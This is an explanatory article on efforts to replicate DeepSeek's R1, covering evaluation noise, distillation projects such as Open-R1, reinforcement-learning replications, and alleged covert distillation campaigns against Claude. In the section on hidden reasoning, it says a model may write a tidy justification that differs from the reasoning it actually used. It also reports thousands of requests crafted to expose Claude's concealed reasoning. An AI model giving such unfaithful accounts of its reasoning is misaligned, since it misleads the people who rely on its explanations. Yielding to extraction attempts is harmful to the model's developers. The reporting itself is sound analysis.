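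Some facts about Beam's training are public. Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* reports that Reflection spent four weeks on reinforcement learning with about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks in nearly a million training environments, which are simulated settings with a task and a way to grade the result. R1-Zero, by comparison, wrote about 5.3 million answers. If the chips ran without interruption, Beam's reinforcement learning took around 7 million GPU-hours, nearly 50 times the total for R1, on much faster hardware. Reflection also planned to publish a technical report with its safety results and to release the safety tests it had built.

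The environments are the part of Beam's recipe that outsiders would find hardest to replace. A group rebuilding R1 could collect contest problems from public websites and check most answers with a short program. To repeat Beam's training, the same group would have to build hundreds of thousands of working environments, each with its own grader, before training began.

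## What counts as replicating a reasoning model

On January 28, 2025, eight days after R1's release, Hugging Face announced a project to build the datasets and training code that DeepSeek had kept back. The title of the launch post, Hugging Face's *Open-R1* (2025), promised "a fully open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1". The plan had three steps:

1. Have R1 write a large set of reasoning traces and train small models on them, as DeepSeek did for its six distilled models.
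2. Repeat the pure reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, using newly collected problems in mathematics, reasoning and code.
3. Take a base model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in several stages, as DeepSeek did for R1.

The engineers hoped to finish in a few weeks using a cluster of 768 Nvidia H100 chips, according to TechCrunch's *Hugging Face researchers are trying to build a more open version* (2025). The project's code page, Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), lists step 1 as completed on May 26, 2025. A year later, the page still had no news of steps 2 and 3.

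Readers objected to the word "reproduction" from the start. One commented under the launch post that nobody could call the project that without evaluation results. An author replied that the post was an introduction to the project, "not a claim that we've reproduced R1 yet". The title used "reproduction" to describe a goal, but people also use the word for very different kinds of finished work.

### Five levels of replication

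In many sciences, reproducing a result means getting it again from the original data and code, and replicating it means applying the same method to new data. (Some fields swap the two terms.) Reproduction can expose a mistake in the original analysis, while replication shows whether the finding holds beyond the original dataset.

Nobody outside DeepSeek can reproduce R1's training in this sense, because the data and code are private. Another reader of the launch post pointed out that, as a result, nobody can tell whether the data or the method is responsible if a rebuilt model scores differently from R1. Outsiders can still do five things that people call replication, and each tests a different claim.

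**Re-evaluating the released model** means running DeepSeek's weights on the same tests DeepSeek used. It requires the weights, prompts and sampling settings, and it can confirm the model's published scores. It is the closest of the five to reproduction in the strict sense, but it cannot confirm anything about the training, because the scores would be the same even if DeepSeek's account of how it made the model were false.

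**Training a small model on R1's outputs** is step 1 of Open-R1. A group needs access to R1 and permission to train on its outputs, which DeepSeek gave, but doesn't need R1's training recipe. Success confirms DeepSeek's claim that a small model can learn to reason well by imitation, but doesn't show how R1 learned to.

One kind of replication repeats the reinforcement learning on another base model. The outside group needs the algorithm, reward rules and prompt from DeepSeek, but uses its own model, problems and code. If accuracy rises, rewarding correct answers works on base models other than V3-Base. A failure is harder to interpret, because the other model may produce too few correct answers to learn from.

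A group could avoid that ambiguity by starting from V3-Base, whose weights are public. R1-Zero's 101,376 GPU-hours would take five and a half days on 768 chips of similar speed. Hugging Face's cluster could therefore have handled one successful run. The harder part was getting a run to succeed without the problems DeepSeek trained on, its code or most of its settings.

**Repeating the whole multi-stage pipeline** is Open-R1's step 3. It requires cold-start examples, the larger fine-tuning set, the reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and settings for every stage. Success would confirm that the stages DeepSeek described are enough to make a model like R1. Having R1 write the cold-start examples that DeepSeek got from R1-Zero would save a long training run, but the new model would then get part of its reasoning from the model it is supposed to replicate.

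**Rebuilding everything, including the base model,** would require V3-Base's 14.8 trillion tokens of training text, or a description good enough to assemble something equivalent, plus several million dollars' worth of computing. Only a full rebuild would show whether R1's abilities depend on something peculiar to V3-Base, such as the OpenAI answers in its training data. Open-R1 never planned to do one. Ai2 built its Olmo 3 reasoning models from scratch, but it followed its own recipe, so its success doesn't verify DeepSeek's.

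Most of the published work is at two of these levels. In *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) surveyed what they call replication studies and divided them mainly into fine-tuning on reasoning traces and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Early projects also described very small experiments as replications. Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, a progress report from the first week of the project of the same name, lists TinyZero, which set out to show R1-Zero's "aha moment" in a model with 3 billion parameters for less than $30.

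This loose usage explains how Open-R1 can be called a reproduction after one step out of three. DeepSeek released eight models, and Open-R1 made a counterpart to one of the smallest. The model card, Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Distill-7B*, claims only that the new model replicates the reasoning capabilities of DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model. Hugging Face also published its own data, code and training logs, so other people can reproduce Open-R1's result in the strict sense. The phrase "fully open reproduction" is therefore fair for the 7B model but misleading if a reader takes it to refer to R1.

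Under a stricter convention, researchers would state the claim before starting the work. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, gives each agent one central claim and a numerical target fixed in advance. An auditor traces every number to the command that produced it and counts missing evidence as failure. For Open-R1's first step, the claim would be that the new 7B model scores as well as DeepSeek's, and testing it would require a rule for when two scores count as equal.

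### How much of a score is chance

The 2024 AIME set that most of these groups use combines two papers and has 30 problems. Suppose a model attempts each problem once and gets half of them right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) for right-or-wrong scores as

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.091$$

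where $p$ is the share of correct answers and $n$ the number of problems. That is about 9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a measured 50% is compatible with a true ability anywhere from 32% to 68%.

The error has two sources. The model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The exam is also a small selection from all the problems its writers could have set, and another selection might have suited the model better or worse. If $x$ is the model's chance of solving a given problem and it attempts each problem $K$ times, Miller's decomposition becomes

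$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right)$$

$\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the variance of those chances from problem to problem, and $\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]$ is the average randomness of a single attempt. Only the second term shrinks as $K$ grows. In Miller's worked example, the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the two quantities 1/12 and 1/6. On a 30-problem exam, that gives these standard errors in percentage points:

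| Attempts per problem | From sampling answers | From the choice of problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 9.1 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| 32 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 |

DeepSeek's 64 attempts at each problem cut the sampling error to about 1 point, but having only 30 problems still leaves more than 5 points of uncertainty.

Measurements agree well with the sampling column. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) split 128 attempts per problem into 16 batches of eight and found a standard deviation of 2.0 points in the AIME 2024 score across batches. With 32 attempts, *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points across three repeats.

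The errors that matter depend on the claim. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that someone who cares only about a particular set of questions can ignore the error from choosing them. This applies to re-evaluation, which tests the same weights on the same 30 problems. A claim that a rebuilt model is as good at mathematics as the original must also account for the error from choosing the problems.

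Miller recommends comparing two models problem by problem, since the same problems tend to be hard for both. If each score has a standard error of 5.3 points, the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of 7.5 points. If the models' chances of success had a correlation of 0.9 across problems, the standard error of the difference would fall to 2.4 points. But this comparison requires each model's results on every problem, and most reports give only the average.

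### Testing the same weights again

Before training anything, Hugging Face checked whether it could match DeepSeek's scores for the six distilled models. On AIME 2024 it averaged 64 attempts per problem:

| Distilled model | DeepSeek | Hugging Face | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 30.7 | +1.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 50.8 | −4.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 65.9 | −3.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 69.7 | −2.9 |
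| Llama 8B | 41.7 | 43.9 | +2.2 |
| Llama 70B | 70.0 | 63.0 | −7.0 |

Hugging Face says these results reproduce DeepSeek's within about one to three standard deviations, and suggests that the differences probably arose because the two companies sampled different numbers of answers. But on AIME both sampled 64 answers per question, so that can't explain the gaps there. With that many answers, the standard error of the difference between two scores is at most about 1.6 points. The gap is then nearly three standard errors for the 7B model and more than four for Llama 70B. Chance is very unlikely to explain the Llama 70B gap.

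The basic settings don't explain it either, because Hugging Face's commands use the same temperature, nucleus-sampling value and length limit as DeepSeek's evaluation. (Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, and nucleus sampling, or top-p, excludes the least likely ones.) That leaves the prompt, the program that extracts and checks answers, the software that runs the model, and the hardware.

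DeepSeek doesn't seem to have consistently inflated its scores. All 18 of Hugging Face's results on MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench are within 2.5 points of DeepSeek's, and five of Hugging Face's six GPQA Diamond results are higher. Hugging Face's own MATH-500 score for the 7B model rose from 91.8% in the project's first week to 94.5% later, with the same weights. DeepSeek reported 92.8%.

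### What the settings can change

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured these effects systematically. The researchers took nine reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, including two of DeepSeek's distilled models, and ran each 20 times on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and a 40-problem version of AMC 2023, an easier contest. They changed only the random seed between runs, the number that determines the software's random choices.

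They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because the standard error of one attempt at each of 30 independent problems can't exceed 9.1 points. In their later ten-run evaluation, DeepSeek's 7B model averaged 52.3% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

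Other choices mattered as well:

- Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved a model's average score by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved it by up to 8. Higher temperatures tended to give better peak scores but less stable ones.
- Lowering the limit on answer length hurt accuracy, because the software cut the model off before it finished.
- Leaving out the chat template, the markup that separates a user's question from the model's reply, consistently lowered the scores of models trained to follow instructions.
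- Running the same test on five computer clusters produced differences of up to 6 points for DeepSeek's 7B model and 8 points for a 1.5B model called OpenRS.

The hardware result is weaker than it looks, because even an average of ten runs has a standard error of about 2 points here. The best and worst of five identical clusters would typically differ by 4 or 5 points through chance alone. The effect of switching evaluation software is also uncertain. The switch left DeepSeek's 1.5B model at 26.6% and lowered another model's score from 22.2% to 17.7%, but each figure is an average of only three runs.

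These choices matter for replication because research groups make them differently. Hochlehnert and colleagues list published AIME results based on anywhere from 1 to 64 attempts per problem, with length limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens and temperatures from 0 to 0.7. Some groups set the temperature to 0, which makes the model always pick its most likely token and removes most of the variation between attempts. Miller advises against using this setting to reduce noise. At temperature 0, a model may always solve a problem it would otherwise solve 60% of the time, and never solve one it would otherwise solve 40% of the time, so its score depends more heavily on which problems are in the exam.

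When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested other groups' models under the same conditions, some reported improvements disappeared. OpenRS had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests after applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 1.5B model. In the standardized evaluation, the three OpenRS models scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the original DeepSeek model.

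The problem persists in newer work. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that Qwen3 models scored lower under its evaluation protocol than their developer reported. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of a later training method, warns that a 3-point gain from a single run is usually noise.

### Training again gives a different model

Averaging scores over many attempts measures the performance of one set of weights more precisely, but it doesn't show how the model would have scored if the developer had trained it again. Even with the same data and settings, a new random seed changes the order of the training examples and, in reinforcement learning, the answers the model learns from.

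Estimates of this variation differ widely. *Consensus as Privileged Context* found a standard deviation of 0.3 points over three training runs. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained one model twice and got scores within 2.1 points of each other on every test except GPQA, where they were 4.0 points apart. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe with only the seed changed and found that the variation between training runs was roughly twice the usual error margin of 3.4 points for a 1,000-item test.

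New training data can affect a model's results more than a new random seed. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained models on three independent sets of data with eight seeds each, on tasks outside contest mathematics. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, and the rest came from the choice of data and from unexplained differences between runs. A group that rebuilds R1 has to collect new data, so it should expect its result to differ somewhat from DeepSeek's even if it follows the method perfectly.

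Few groups measure any of this, because every repeat costs as much as the original run. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) checked 15 papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning and found evidence of repeated training in one. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, adds that most published runs are ones that worked. DeepSeek, too, published results for just one R1-Zero, so outsiders don't know how much a second run's score with the same recipe would have differed from 77.9% on AIME.

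A small difference also doesn't prove that two models are equal, since a noisy test can miss a real gap. To show that they are equivalent, a group has to decide beforehand how large a gap it would tolerate, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. *An Imperfect Verifier* set no such limit in advance, and acknowledges that its comparisons don't prove models equal.

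Open-R1's 7B model scored 52.7% on AIME 2024, 1.4 points above the 51.3% that DeepSeek's 7B model scored in the same comparison, but 2.8 points below the 55.5% that DeepSeek had reported. The side-by-side result is the better measure because it removes most differences in software and prompts. Assuming 64 attempts per problem, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 points behind to 5 points ahead. The two models are therefore equal on those 30 problems if the tolerance is 5 points, but the result is inconclusive if it is 3 points. On MATH-500, Open-R1's model was clearly behind.

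## Rebuilding the model from its outputs

The one step Open-R1 finished, training a small model on R1's reasoning traces, was also the one that required the fewest resources. A group needs problems, access to R1 and enough computing power to fine-tune a small model. Within about a hundred days of R1's release, Zhang and colleagues compared eight outside projects that had published reasoning data for this purpose, nearly all of it generated by R1.

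### From problems to a student model

Researchers call the model that writes the traces the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. The projects differ in detail, but the work usually goes like this:

1. Collect problems with known answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, from contests, older datasets and the web.
2. Remove duplicates, along with any problem that also appears in the tests. Otherwise the student may score well by remembering answers.
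3. Pick out the hard problems. The Light-R1 project had a model with 1.5 billion parameters attempt about a million mathematics problems and kept the ones it usually got wrong.
4. Have R1 write a trace for each problem, or several. Open-R1 collected two to four.
5. Check the final answers and throw out the traces that got them wrong.
6. Fine-tune the student on the rest.

The last step minimizes the loss

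$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,c)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(c \mid q)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,c)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(c_t \mid q, c_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $q$ a question, $c$ the teacher's trace with its final answer, and $\pi_\theta(c \mid q)$ the probability that the student, with weights $\theta$, would write exactly that text. The second form splits the text into tokens, where $c_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $c_{<t}$ is everything before it. A token to which the student gives a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11 to the loss, while one given 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore changes the student most where R1 wrote something the student was unlikely to write, such as a recheck of a line that looked fine.

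This gives the student much more feedback than GRPO, which gives a single reward for a whole answer. A trace of 6,000 tokens provides 6,000 small corrections. The student also doesn't have to solve the problem first, so distillation can teach a model that would learn nothing from reinforcement learning because it never gets an answer right.

But the formula contains no reward, so the student imitates a wrong trace as readily as a correct one, which is why the checking in step 5 matters. Most groups checked answers much as DeepSeek had, using a comparison program for mathematics, tests for code and a language model as judge for the rest. The choice of checker can determine how much data survives. For Bespoke-Stratos, a set of about 17,000 traces, 25% of the mathematics examples passed a rule-based checker and 73% passed when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Either the rules were rejecting a lot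 of correct answers written in an unexpected form, or the judge was lenient, and we can't tell which from the two percentages alone.

Groups were less careful about keeping test questions out of their training data. Zhang and colleagues found that only two of the projects, Light-R1 and LIMO, explicitly described removing problems that overlap with standard tests. Light-R1's developers reported that some MATH-500 problems had leaked into several public datasets, including those of OpenThoughts, Bespoke-Stratos and Open-R1.

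### How much data, and which starting model

The projects used very different amounts of data. The largest set, AM, has 1.4 million examples and, like DeepSeek's own, includes some general conversation. OpenThoughts covers mathematics, code, science and puzzles. The s1 project filtered 59,000 questions down to 1,000, aiming for problems that were hard, varied and well written. These figures are for its second version, s1K-1.1, which uses traces from R1. LIMO kept only 817 examples, chosen from tens of millions of candidates. It is only partly a distillation of R1, because its traces also came from human experts and other models.

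| Project | Training examples | Starting model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 800,000 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 |
| | | Qwen2.5-32B base | 72.6 |
| AM | 1.4 million | Qwen2.5-32B base | 72.7 |
| | | Qwen2.5-72B base | 76.5 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.3 |
| | | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 68.0 |
| Light-R1 | 76,000, then 3,600 harder ones | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 73.0 |
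| s1 | 1,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 56.7 |
| LIMO | 817 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 57.1 |

Among the models with 32 billion parameters in the table, about a thousand examples get a student to 57%, Light-R1's 76,000 get it to 73%, and a further million or so bring no visible improvement. These results probably show roughly how the score depends on the amount of data, but the starting models also differ. DeepSeek and AM began with plain base models. The other projects in the table used Instruct versions, which Qwen's developers had already trained to follow instructions and answer questions, and which Zhang and colleagues describe as stronger. The student in s1 therefore had less left to learn from its thousand examples.

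Comparisons between the smaller models can be misleading. The Synthetic-1 project collected 894,000 examples from R1, more than DeepSeek used, but its 7B student scored 30.0% on AIME 2024, against 55.5% for DeepSeek's. DeepSeek had started from a model specialized in mathematics, while Synthetic-1 used a general-purpose one. The problems and training settings also differed, so the starting model may not explain the whole 25-point gap, but the extra data didn't close it.

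These projects are also less independent of one another than one might expect from their number. Many took problems from the same public collection, NuminaMath, and every student model in the table comes from the Qwen2.5 family. Each score comes from the project's own paper and was measured under that project's own test settings.

### Open-R1's finished step

Open-R1's 7B model allows a cleaner comparison because Hugging Face started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same model DeepSeek had used. Hugging Face's first attempt fell short. In February 2025 the project released 220,000 mathematics problems with traces from R1, and Hugging Face announced that models trained on them matched DeepSeek's distilled ones. Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Qwen-7B* describes the model trained on the better part of that set. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, that model scored 90.6% on MATH-500, close to DeepSeek's 7B, but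 only 36.7% on AIME 2024.

About 100,000 R1 solutions to 10,000 programming-contest problems came out in March. Hugging Face reports that a 32B model trained on them beat R1 on a set of very hard olympiad programming problems, so a model trained on another model's outputs in one subject can outperform it in that subject.

The set that completed step 1 in May, Mixture-of-Thoughts, has 350,000 checked traces in mathematics, programming and science. Hugging Face tuned the mathematics and programming portions separately before combining them. It also adjusted how the student encodes the positions of tokens, so that it could handle texts of 32,000 tokens, and then went through the data five times. The training ran on eight GPUs, compared with 512 for R1-Zero. Hugging Face tested the result, OpenR1-Distill-7B, side by side with DeepSeek's model:

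| Test | OpenR1-Distill-7B | DeepSeek's distilled 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.4 | 37.4 |

The three small leads are within the noise expected from tests of this size. The 4.5-point deficit on MATH-500 is harder to attribute to noise, especially since leaked test problems would have raised the score. Hugging Face tracked AIME, GPQA Diamond and an earlier version of LiveCodeBench during training, but doesn't list MATH-500 among those tests. The engineers may have made choices that favored the tests they tracked, though one result is weak evidence for that. Even so, they came close to matching DeepSeek's model with fewer than half as many examples and none of DeepSeek's data.

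Steps 2 and 3 were still unfinished in May 2026, although Hugging Face had written a GRPO training script and reward code for programming contests. The script's main example starts from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, which has already learned from R1. The examples with programming rewards start from small Qwen models already trained to follow instructions. R1-Zero started from a base model, so none of these runs would replicate it.

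*OpenThoughts* reports that a larger dataset of a million examples produced the first model trained on public reasoning data to match DeepSeek's distilled 32B. The team then ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build such a dataset and trained a 7B model, OpenThinker3, that scored 53% on AIME 2025, 15.3 points above DeepSeek's 7B. The paper also reports a score of 54% on GPQA Diamond, a lead of 20.5 points. That implies about 33% for DeepSeek's 7B, which scored 49.1% in DeepSeek's own tests and 52.4% in Hugging Face's, so most of the lead probably comes from how the team tested the older model. OpenThinker3's teacher was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, so its success isn't evidence about R1's traces.

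### What a good student proves about its teacher

Distillation confirms that R1's traces can teach other models to reason, but it can't show whether the recipe in DeepSeek's report produces a model capable of writing those traces. If DeepSeek had trained R1 in an entirely different way and made up the four-stage account, the traces would still be the same text, and Hugging Face would have ended up with the same 7B model.

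Training on R1's outputs does use one part of the recipe, because R1's third stage, fine-tuning on a checkpoint's correct answers, is nearly the same procedure. But DeepSeek took those answers from a model it was still training. The outside groups used the finished R1, so they skipped the reinforcement learning that someone without R1 would have to get right.

Many people will not care that the model was trained on R1's outputs. A company that wants a model to check students' algebra needs one that works and fits on its hardware, and a 7B model can run on a single GPU while R1 needs many. Open-R1 gives that company most of what it would want from an open model. The dataset and training code are public, so the company can drop a subject, add its own problems and train again.

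The argument is weaker for anyone who wants R1's full ability. OpenR1-Distill-7B scores 52.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.8% for R1. Most of the outside datasets also contain no ordinary conversation or writing, which made up about a quarter of DeepSeek's examples, so models trained on them may be poor general assistants. A group that only knows how to distill also depends on others to supply the next teacher model.

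R1's MIT license made training on its outputs legally simple. The license doesn't forbid using outputs to train a competitor, and its main condition is that copies keep the copyright and license notice. Even that condition arguably doesn't apply to a student model, which contains none of R1's weights. Hugging Face released its 7B student under a different license, Apache 2.0. Groups without the hardware to run R1 could buy traces through DeepSeek's paid service. Every group still had to respect the license of the model it started from.

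### Distilling a closed model

The six steps require text from the teacher model but not its weights, and anyone with an account can buy such text from a closed model. Developers of closed models usually forbid customers to train competing models on this text, and in 2026 several accused Chinese companies of doing so on a huge scale.

OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives on February 12. In the letter, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work and described Chinese companies that reach the models through third-party routing services, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Google documented similar attempts against its Gemini models, according to Just Security.

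Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, gave the most detailed figures. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23, attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that in June Anthropic told senators about nearly 29 million more exchanges, from accounts it linked to Alibaba. By September the count was far higher. The last two columns below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and all the counts are minimums.

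| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

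Alibaba's total is almost 190 times the size of DeepSeek's whole fine-tuning set for R1, but an exchange is not necessarily a training example. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers its replies, and saved at least some of those replies for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up traces it already had. Other requests had Claude grade answers or help build training software. Only part of this heavy use was distillation in the sense of the formula above.

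A low count is not reassuring either. The 150,000 exchanges in the February report would make a larger dataset than OpenThoughts' first, and s1 got a strong result from 1,000 traces. Anthropic reports that its own experiments produced substantial gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

How much the accused companies actually gained is unknown. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* quotes Anthropic's head of threat intelligence calling the gains "substantial", but notes that the company could not put a precise figure on them. Anthropic says it identified the companies through network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other firms. Outsiders can't inspect those records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The US government has since backed the charge. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence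 Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six developers and calls distillation the core of their strategy. (It also says DeepSeek used American models' outputs to train R1, a separate dispute.)

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered Fox News when it published its report in February. The Chinese government responded in July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations, saying they lacked evidence and a legal basis. It also called them a double standard, saying American companies distill Chinese models too. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reported that month that some outside researchers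 also saw no proof in the case of K3.

The ministry's point about American companies is weak where the Chinese model's license allows distillation, as R1's does. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method and objects to doing it covertly and without permission. Developers can add new traces late in training, which weakens the ministry's other argument, that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones to be copies. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

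### What hidden reasoning prevents

R1 prints its whole reasoning trace, whereas OpenAI hid o1's and Anthropic now gives users a summary of Claude's. Hiding or summarizing the trace removes most of $c$ from the distiller's loss. The student is left with a question, a summary and a finished answer, without the false starts and corrections it was supposed to imitate. The distiller can ask for a fuller explanation, but the model may then write a tidy justification that differs from the reasoning it used.

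This protection is imperfect. Anthropic describes one company that tried more than 12,000 requests designed to expose Claude's reasoning. The great majority failed, but the company used the few that worked to launch a larger campaign. Developers can also buy conversations that resellers have recorded. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers that trade harder to stop than direct attacks.

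Hiding the reasoning trace does even less to protect skills that are visible in the output. When a model writes a program or operates other software, the customer has to receive the code and commands, and a student model can learn from both. A closed model used as a grader is similarly exposed, because its verdicts can serve as rewards in someone else's reinforcement learning. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which it never opened to the general public.

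## Repeating the reinforcement learning

R1-Zero was remarkable because a base model learned to reason by having a program reward its correct answers. Distillation skips that training, which several groups tried to repeat in early 2025 without using R1's traces.

Few outside groups could train a model as large as R1-Zero, but DeepSeek's January report also included a result for a smaller model. The company had applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model, and the trained model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. Outsiders could start from the same weights, so a much lower score would suggest that the report had left out something important.

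### Small models and easy problems

The quickest attempt was online by January 24, four days after R1's release. In *TinyZero*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 3, 8 and 25 can reach 49 with 3 × 8 + 25. A program can check any answer by doing the arithmetic. Tom's Hardware reported in *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30* that a model with 3 billion parameters learned to search for solutions and verify its own work. The TinyZero team released its code, with a training script set up for two GPUs.

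The headline overstates what TinyZero showed. The project showed that rewarding correct answers can teach a small model to solve one kind of puzzle, and that almost anyone can afford to run the training. It didn't test whether the same training produces a model that can solve contest mathematics problems.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, ran GRPO on ten base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek-Math families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each run used about 8,000 problems from MATH and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. All ten models improved on average across six mathematics tests. Qwen2.5-32B went from 4.5% to 27.2% on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts, which is a large gain but still 20 points short of DeepSeek's trial. (In a single run, the same trained model scored 36.7%.)

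Zeng and colleagues found that the difficulty of the problems has to suit the model. Mistral-7B's training collapsed on the harder MATH problems, where it rarely found a correct answer to learn from, while Qwen2.5-7B did worse as the problems got easier. Both results fit how GRPO works, since a group of answers that are all wrong or all right provides no signal. DeepSeek's January report did not describe the difficulty of its problems in any detail, so each outside group had to find a suitable range by trial and error.

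A strict format rule also hurt training. When Zeng and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to any answer without the required box around its final result, Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed and Qwen2.5-7B got worse in the later stages. The rule penalized even correct reasoning if the final result wasn't boxed. DeepSeek's format reward is milder because it adds to the accuracy reward without canceling it.

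The team also tested DeepSeek's reason for skipping supervised fine-tuning. It fine-tuned Mistral-24B on about 15,000 short worked solutions before the reinforcement learning. The model started with higher scores than it had without fine-tuning but finished with lower ones, and longer fine-tuning made the final result worse. This supports DeepSeek's view that imitating ordinary solutions limits exploration. It isn't evidence against R1's cold start, which used long traces full of checking and reconsideration. Zeng and colleagues promised to release their code, models and analysis tools.

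### Matching DeepSeek's score with PPO

In March 2025, Hu, Zhang and colleagues matched DeepSeek's trial with a simpler setup in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. The team, from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 129,000 problems, mostly public mathematics questions. They first had a language model attempt the problems, then removed those it solved too often or never.

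Hu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no reward for format. The base model still quickly learned to use the required tags, because the grading program looked for the answer only inside them. The researchers also dropped the KL term, which penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy, and used PPO instead of GRPO.

A setting called $\lambda$ controls how much PPO relies on its value model, $V$, which predicts the final reward from the text so far. If later rewards count as much as immediate ones, the advantage of the token at position $t$ is

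$$A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k\,\delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the text before that token and $r_t$ is the reward for it, which is zero until the answer ends. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a common default, the final reward counts for only $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, of its value for a token 100 places earlier. The early part of a long trace therefore depends almost entirely on the value model's guesses. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving $A_t = R - V(s_t)$, the final reward minus the prediction. This is close to GRPO's advantage, except that a learned prediction replaces the group's average.

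Hu and colleagues found that PPO training was stable with $\lambda$ set to 1 and unstable at 0.95. DeepSeek knew this too, but didn't publish it until September. In Guo and colleagues' comparison of PPO and GRPO, PPO did poorly or well depending on $\lambda$. GRPO uses fewer computing resources, but outsiders didn't need it to get DeepSeek's result.

| Test | Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | DeepSeek's 32B trial |
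|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 48.1 | 47.0 |
| MATH-500 | 92.2 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.5 | 55.0 |

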